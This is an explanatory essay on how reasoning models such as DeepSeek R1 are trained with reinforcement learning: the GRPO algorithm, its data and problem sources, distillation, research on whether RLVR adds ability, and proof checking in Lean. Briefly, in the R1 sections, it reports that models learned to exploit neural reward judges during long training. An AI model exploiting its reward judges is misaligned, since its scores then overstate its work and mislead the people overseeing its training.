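DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of how to reason. The prompt asked only for a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own markers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored each attempt, giving equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the attempt followed the format. The program checked mathematics answers against stored ones and checked code by running tests. It did not score the reasoning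 itself. Guo and colleagues decided against using another neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The low starting score slightly exaggerates the gain from reinforcement learning, because a base model has had no training in answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after conventional further training, scored 39.2%, and R1-Zero's final score is still about twice that.

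The answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. In one solution highlighted in the paper, the model stops, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and goes back over the equation from the beginning. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, so the longer limit may explain some of what looks like a sudden discovery.

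The published settings also give an upper limit on how much data the model generated. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or 5.3 million attempts in all. Given the length limits (32,768 tokens at first, then 65,536), those attempts can't have come to more than about 211 billion tokens. Before these details were public, Epoch AI had worked with an estimate of 2 trillion tokens for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly ten times as many. R1's later stages can't make up the difference, because they took less than half as much computing time as R1-Zero. DeepSeek puts the whole programme, from R1-Zero to the finished R1, at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the roughly $6 million that Epoch gives for pretraining the base model. Epoch had assumed about a million dollars, or about 20%.

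### How the training rule scores an attempt

To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If the rewards in a group are r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

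| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

The full rule adds two brakes. For each attempt, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the group average of

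min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

The clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good attempt has become sufficiently more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, which let R1-Zero move far from where it began.

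The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model of similar size to predict how an unfinished attempt will turn out. That prediction is hard when the first model may revise its reasoning several pages later. GRPO avoids it by comparing each attempt with the others.

The model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds (the top and bottom rows of the table), because each reward then equals the mean. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half of them do. On a standard set of mathematics problems in five grades of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest grades and stayed there, while its score on the hardest grade climbed from about 55% to 90%. By the end, even the hardest problems in a collection like that would produce mostly groups of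 all-correct attempts. A fixed stock of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the developer has to find harder ones.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese within a single solution and did poorly at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek started again from the base model, this time with a "cold start", in which the model learned to imitate a small set of readable examples before any reinforcement learning.

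Models wrote most of the text in these examples and people edited it. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and a program kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then gave their versions to a language model as a guide for rewriting more of the data, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly because users prefer reasoning in the first person. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek cautions that it engineered this vivid style and that the style is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

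The scores support that account. The model trained on the cold-start set was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but scored lower on AIME, at 59.0%, a drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to the set's small size. A round of reinforcement learning then raised its AIME score to 74.0%. That round included a reward for staying in one language, which DeepSeek kept for readability even though it slightly lowered performance.

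DeepSeek then applied rejection sampling to a large collection of problems, discarding solutions that were wrong, mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. When a simple rule couldn't grade an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and code. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, many of them from the set it had used to train V3. V3 wrote a chain of thought for some of these, and human annotators checked the output for accuracy.

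DeepSeek used the combined set to train a fresh copy of the base model. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, a little higher than the model whose solutions it had learned from. This resembles one round of the loop Gwern described, in which a model's filtered solutions train its successor, although here the successor had the same base model and the improvement was small. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens, equal to 0.03% of the pretraining text. Training on it changed how the model behaved, but the set would add very little to the supply of pretraining text.

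The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still checked answers to reasoning problems automatically, but for general requests it had to use trained models as judges. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and the other on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek added the general requests and these judges only for the final 400 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit the judges.

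| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| Base model after cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| Base model retrained on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1, after the last stage | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 87.6% |

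Human editing and ranking greatly improved performance on open-ended requests but made little difference on AIME. R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA than every later version, and it beat the finished R1 by 88.1% to 78.8% on a Chinese high-school olympiad. For mathematics and science, then, most of the gain came from data the model generated itself, and people did not have to show it how to reason. The evidence is less clear for programming, where the rating rose at every stage.

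### Smaller models trained on R1's solutions

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples for distillation. It trained six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% |
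| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion, distilled | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The smallest model beats GPT-4o by a wide margin on contest mathematics but does much worse on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. The model evidently learned much more from the examples about how to work through problems than about facts.

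For the last row, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. On AIME, it scored 26 points lower than the distilled model of the same size. So a small model gains more from training on a stronger model's good solutions than from a long run of reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

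### What people supplied

Guo and colleagues write that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. The supplement shows how much human work remains without that annotation.

| Human input | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | Web pages and e-books, with some model-written answers among them |
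| Mathematics problems with answers | 26,000 | Exams and competitions, up to international olympiads |
| Programming problems with tests | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes | Contest-style problems and real software projects |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 22,000 | Mostly chemistry and biology |
| Logic problems | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web, and others that programs generated |
| Edited examples of reasoning | Thousands | R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten and checked |
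| Examples on other subjects | About 200,000 | Partly from DeepSeek-V3's training set |
| General requests | 66,000 on helpfulness, 12,000 on harmlessness | Partly public datasets and consenting users |

The reasoning problems in the table add up to about 80,000, or 88,000 with the bug fixes. But the training schedule in the *Nature* article implies about 208,000 problems, since 10,400 steps of 32 problems make up 1.6 passes through the data. The supplement may list R1's problems rather than R1-Zero's. Either set is tiny compared with the pretraining text. At the average lengths DeepSeek gives, the mathematics, science and logic questions total about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the base model's pretraining data.

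However, olympiad committees and exam boards spent decades writing the mathematics problems. DeepSeek did not need to commission new ones, but a developer can draw on that archive only once. DeepSeek used only problems from competitions held before 2023, to keep them separate from the test questions. It also left out every problem that asks for a proof, because it could not reliably mark proofs.

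The tests for code show how synthetic data can depend on human work that is easy to miss. The official tests for 7,655 problems from two contest sites were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then discarded tests that rejected correct human submissions and selected those that caught errors in incorrect ones. Thousands of contestants had thus unknowingly helped check the synthetic tests.

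R1 improved much less in areas where DeepSeek lacked problems and quick ways to check answers. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on practical software engineering because each test run took a long time and, according to the company, the relevant training data was "very limited". On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems and V3 solved 42.0%. That gap of 7.2 points compares with 40 points on AIME.

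### Microsoft's larger collection of problems

A newer model shows how the demand for problems changed as reasoning training grew. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a reasoning model that the company built without distillation from other developers' models. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, adding no model-written text and trying to filter out any that was already on the web. As with R1-Zero, reinforcement learning began from a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 75% for R1.

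DeepSeek's base model was trained on data that included answers from OpenAI's models, so some of its ability could have come from them. Microsoft's result makes that explanation unlikely for reasoning models in general, although the company did use language models to prepare and grade its training problems.

Microsoft AI assembled more than 5 million problems in science, mathematics and contest programming, over sixty times DeepSeek's 80,000, and classed about 550,000 of them as the most challenging. They came from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and paid suppliers. Language models found the questions in scanned books, matched them to answers printed elsewhere in the volume, and rewrote multiple-choice questions and proofs so that each had a single answer to check. Models also vetted the human answers. If the strongest model rarely agreed with the stored answer, a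 judge compared the two without knowing which was which, and Microsoft dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer. Microsoft took a further 160,000 programming problems from selected sources and suppliers, because few books print problems with thorough tests.

For software engineering, Microsoft needed complete RL environments. It began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. About 4.9 million were suitable and linked to a description of the problem they fixed. An AI agent built a working copy of the software for 2.1 million of those, and 265,617, or about one in 400 of the original changes, passed all the remaining checks and became practice tasks. Each task is based on a bug that a person reported, a repair that a person made and a test for it.

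Microsoft also had models invent tasks. Models wrote new problems and tests for existing software that ran properly but came with a poor problem description. For practice with tools such as booking systems, they created more than 150 simulated environments and 130,000 tasks from plain-English descriptions. The models therefore supplied the questions as well as the attempts. In the R1 recipe, only some of the logic puzzles went this far.

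Much of this effort goes into keeping problems at the right difficulty. Microsoft used a version of GRPO and had its model make 16 attempts at each problem before making a full set of 128. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the 16 succeeded, it set the problem aside. After the full set, it trained on the problem only if between 10% and 80% of the attempts had succeeded. This filtering excludes problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, so a large part of even a very large collection is of no use to a particular model at a given time.

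Microsoft also retrained its models on their own earlier solutions, partly to recover from crashed runs and partly to carry progress over to a newer base model. The second use is an example of Gwern's claim that a successor need not be the same model. Training on about a million solutions was enough to match the model that generated them. Training on solutions to many different problems worked better than training on many solutions to the same problems. More surprisingly, solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. The correctness of each transcript seems to matter less at this step than Gwern's argument and DeepSeek's filtering suggest, and the variety of the problems seems to matter more.

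### When a thousand examples are enough

Other researchers got good results with far fewer problems than the millions Microsoft collected. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 selected questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when they forced it to continue reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6%. Similarly, the few thousand examples in R1's cold start raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%.

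The reinforcement learning can also be small. Microsoft's earlier Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI estimates that this used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power of pretraining. But for both Phi-4-reasoning and s1, a stronger model had already done the computationally demanding work. Phi-4-reasoning had learned from solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, and s1 from examples by a Google model.

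Nobody can teach contest mathematics from scratch in a thousand examples. The model must have already learned the algebra and number theory, and the examples must mostly have shown it how to use them in long solutions, by trying something, checking it and going back. R1-Zero's training also suggests that the base model already had much of the knowledge it needed. Each of its 5.3 million attempts was marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information, so all the information about correctness from those checks would fit in about 670 kilobytes. This doesn't prove that the base model could already do everything R1-Zero could, because practice can build a lot of skill from very little information, as it did for AlphaZero.

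DeepSeek's failures are further evidence that the results depend heavily on the base model. Its first attempts at reinforcement learning, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed. The answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate, and the method began to work only when DeepSeek moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that model size was decisive. Yet it also reports a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. DeepSeek chose that model because it was released in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have been trained on any reasoning model's output. It was no larger than the models that had failed, but it specialized in mathematics, and the ability it already had may explain why reinforcement learning worked.

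If so, R1 needed few new human examples partly because its base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human text, including a lot of worked mathematics and code. Microsoft AI repeatedly found that selecting pretraining text more carefully improved its models' later results on reasoning tests. A shortage of good text would therefore hold back reasoning models too.

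## Tests of whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what pretraining gave

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may only make a model more reliable on problems that its base model could already solve. If so, pretraining data still limits what a model can solve, and the scores of o1 and R1 don't show otherwise. If RLVR also lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't, then the model's own checked attempts can add something that the human text lacked.

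### Giving both models more attempts

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so pass@256 is about 92%. Averaged over a test, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

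Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single try while lowering the share of problems it can solve in many tries. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, training might raise the rate to 60% on the first but lower it to zero on the second. The average would rise from 1% to 30%, but the trained model could solve only the first problem, however many tries it got.

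| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is thirty times as accurate, yet it can no longer solve half the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six tests ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model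 was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME results, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt but also fell behind with more.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves. During training, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The base model could therefore sometimes solve many problems that the trained models did not solve reliably. The base model would also readily have written the trained model's solutions, judging by the probabilities it gave their tokens, but this check covered only two AIME problems.

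Distillation, by contrast, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. After training on R1's solutions, the model beat its base model at every k. But this doesn't show where R1 got the ability. R1's base model is almost a hundred times larger than the Qwen model, so the Qwen model may have learned things that R1 gained in pretraining as well as things it gained from reinforcement learning.

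### Lucky guesses and short training

One objection is that a model can stumble on a right answer given enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The AIME sample is tiny, but guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes. It explains even less in programming, where a program has to pass every test.

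The length of training is a more serious problem. One of the programming models in the comparison had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

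In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). ProRL argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The choice of tasks may matter as much as the length of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) points out that pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming heavily, while ProRL improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks where base models were weak. On familiar material, reinforcement learning has little room to improve on a base model that is given hundreds of attempts.

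*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a later paper, found that the training both drew out existing ability and added to it. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the earlier version of the model solved all 29. In another run, progress had apparently stopped, but 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored improvements in format.

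The difference between a more reliable model and a more able one also shrinks as tasks get longer. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each step of a 20-step problem right, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Training has then given the model a solution it could not produce in practice before, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

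### When random rewards work

If RLVR mainly draws out existing ability, the rewards may not need to be very accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case by rewarding attempts at random. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often gave no improvement in other model families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2.

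Random rewards should cancel out, since they reinforce each habit as often as they discourage it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clip, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. Under random rewards, the clip tends to push a probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 85% and a clip of 20%. The limits are 0.8 × 85% = 68% and 1.2 × 85% = 102%. Because no probability can exceed 100%, the token can cross the lower limit but never the upper one, so on balance training makes it more likely. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, can cross either, and gets no such push.

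Training with random rewards strengthens what a model already tends strongly to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often wrote its math solutions as computer code without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% with this training, and in this model the habit is associated with higher scores.

Wu and colleagues instead attributed most of the gain to memorization. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

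| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, so its pretraining text almost certainly contained many of them along with their solutions. To get problems the models had not already seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps and trained the models on those. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Training with correct rewards also raised Qwen's score above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. This suggests a gain in ability, although 16 attempts is a much weaker test than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed. Llama did not exceed its own original best of 16, even with correct rewards.

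Some of the original gain also came from how the base model was measured. Qwen's base model scores much lower when questions are in a chat format it hasn't learned, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reports of gains from reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the score its base model gets with a standard prompt and a few worked examples.

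Contamination weakens the evidence on both sides. A gain on an old test may come from better recall, so it is poor evidence that RLVR teaches anything. But Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen models and used MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so their base models may have remembered some of the answers they reached at large k. Memory is unlikely to explain the result on Minerva, though, where Qwen could complete almost none of the problems. The Llama base model also overtook its trained version.

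Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too weak to produce the gains, and that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still calls the question open and notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

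Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) connect the puzzle to pretraining in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took publicly released copies of OLMo 2, saved at many stages of its training, and gave each the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 0.4 percentage points to accuracy. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Soon after the model moved on to mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, however, and random rewards made some later copies worse.

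The two results with correct rewards matter more for the data question. The problems, the verifier and the amount of practice were the same, and the difference came from nearly four trillion tokens of pretraining. Ordinary test scores before reinforcement learning did not show that difference well. Two copies of the model that both scored 3.5% beforehand reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Mao and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so the copy from later in pretraining may already have been able to find many of the answers with enough attempts.

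### Experiments that control the pretraining data

Nobody outside Alibaba can check all of Qwen's pretraining data. Several groups have therefore trained small models on artificial tasks, where they know exactly what the training data contained before reinforcement learning began. These experiments show that RLVR can extend a model's abilities beyond what pretraining gave it, but usually only slightly.

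Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem needed, and pretraining included only problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, just as in Yue's tests. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, pass@128 on problems harder than any in pretraining rose by up to 42 points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the models almost never solved, helped much less. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't account for the gains.

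They also varied the setting of the problems, for example by asking about teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. If pretraining contained no examples of the second setting, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. With 1%, the skill transferred to problems with up to 20 operations, even though the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. RLVR therefore depended on pretraining to cover the new setting, but a small share of simple examples was enough.

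A model may also need to have seen each method of solution. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. Half the problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. From worked examples, one version of the model learned only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third a mixture of the two. All three scored about 80% on short problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained them on longer ones with reinforcement learning.

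| Methods in the worked examples | Accuracy on longer problems before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The third model learned to choose the right method for each problem. The other two improved at the method they knew, or were already close to perfect at it, but neither discovered the other method. Practice on problems no longer than the worked examples did not improve either method. The runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that longer training on hard problems may produce new methods.

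Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a longer experiment and did see new methods appear. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", for example, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time, the only method it had seen in pretraining, took too many tokens on the harder problems. On the two hardest groups, of 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts.

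It did so by learning shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the single-rule steps at around 12,500, so they would not have shown up in a short run. The two hardest groups of problems were harder than any used in the reinforcement learning. The model had learned the shortcuts on easier problems, where it could earn rewards, and then used them on the harder ones.

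Rejection sampling worked less well on the same problems. It improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, because it trained the model to copy successful attempts whole, including any invalid steps that happened not to spoil the answer. GRPO also uses failed attempts, making a step less likely if it appears more often in them than in successful ones. Gwern's plan for training a successor on o1's solutions kept only the successes, so it would lose the information from failed attempts.

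The result held in a real language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits by removing one component at a time, then gave it problems too long to finish that way within the length limit. The model rarely solved them in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required. But the length limit made these problems hard, and with more room the original model might have solved many of them by removing one component at a time.

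The shortcuts appeared reliably only if pretraining had shown several shortening steps in a row. The same share of shortening steps scattered among other moves was not enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence on pretraining data. A model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct mistakes, and later training came too late to teach it the skill properly. R1-Zero's habit of stopping to check its work may therefore have depended on the false starts and corrections that people leave in ordinary web text.

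*Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026, still describes RLVR as mostly sharpening reasoning the base model already has, though it accepts that prolonged training can extend that reasoning. The controlled experiments fit that description, but their models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest developers train on far more problems for far longer. Models proved new theorems in 2026, which is a reason to think that training at that scale can extend reasoning further.

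### How much text a model still needs

Even if reinforcement learning creates new abilities, better pretraining may still make it more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

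A model's pretraining loss closely predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most, so more reinforcement learning did not let the weaker base models catch up. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model saved after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

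The chess models also show how a flat pass@k curve can hide new discoveries. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

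Shen and colleagues then estimated the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The remaining pretraining still needed about the amount of data given by the compute-optimal rule. Because that amount grows with the square root of pretraining compute, moving 28% of a budget to reinforcement learning reduces the text needed by only 15% (√0.72 ≈ 0.85). These shares come from chess and may differ for a large language model. But if the pattern holds, a developer with a bigger budget should use a larger share of it for reinforcement learning and will still need more text.

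## Mathematics and code, where a machine checks the answer

In mathematics, DeepSeek and Microsoft trained their models mainly on problems with stored answers. The case for synthetic data is strongest when a proof checker is used. The checker needs no stored answer, so a model can also learn from its own proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, is a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. A statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. For example, the statement might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof represents the numbers as 2m and 2n and gives m + n as half their sum. Lean then checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). With m + n + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and the kernel, a small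 program at Lean's core, has to accept every one.

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems already checked in Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, cites Mathlib as the main reason to use Lean instead of a similar language.

An exact check matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. A judge that wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000 would pass about ten bad proofs along with the good one, and a model trained on those eleven would mostly learn to write convincing mistakes. Lean would pass only the good one, so the developer can let the model search for as long as the computing power lasts without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

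Programming has a similar check, because running a program shows what it does with a given input. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so passing them proves less than a Lean proof does.

### AlphaProof

A model needs problems to practise on as well as a checker. The web has a great deal of mathematics in English but very little in the formal language Lean. In *DeepMind’s latest*, a news report about Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, Thomas Hubert, the AlphaProof paper's lead author, called this shortage the major difficulty of working with formal languages.

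DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million mathematics problems into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. A neural network suggested steps, a search like AlphaZero's explored where they led, and Lean checked the result. The network learned from the proofs that passed, which helped it find harder ones.

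Some of the translations were wrong, but that did less harm than one might expect. A translation that leaves out the word "positive" produces a different problem, which may be false. It is still a definite statement, so AlphaProof can try to prove or refute it, and Lean can check the attempt just as exactly. With stored answers, the same mistranslation would give the model a question paired with the wrong answer.

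People supplied something at every stage:

| Stage | What the system did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learned to predict text | The text |
| Translation | Wrote 80 million statements in Lean | About a million problems |
| Practice | Searched for proofs and learned from those that passed | Lean and Mathlib |
| Olympiad | Wrote and practised on variations of the contest problems | The six problems, translated into Lean by hand |

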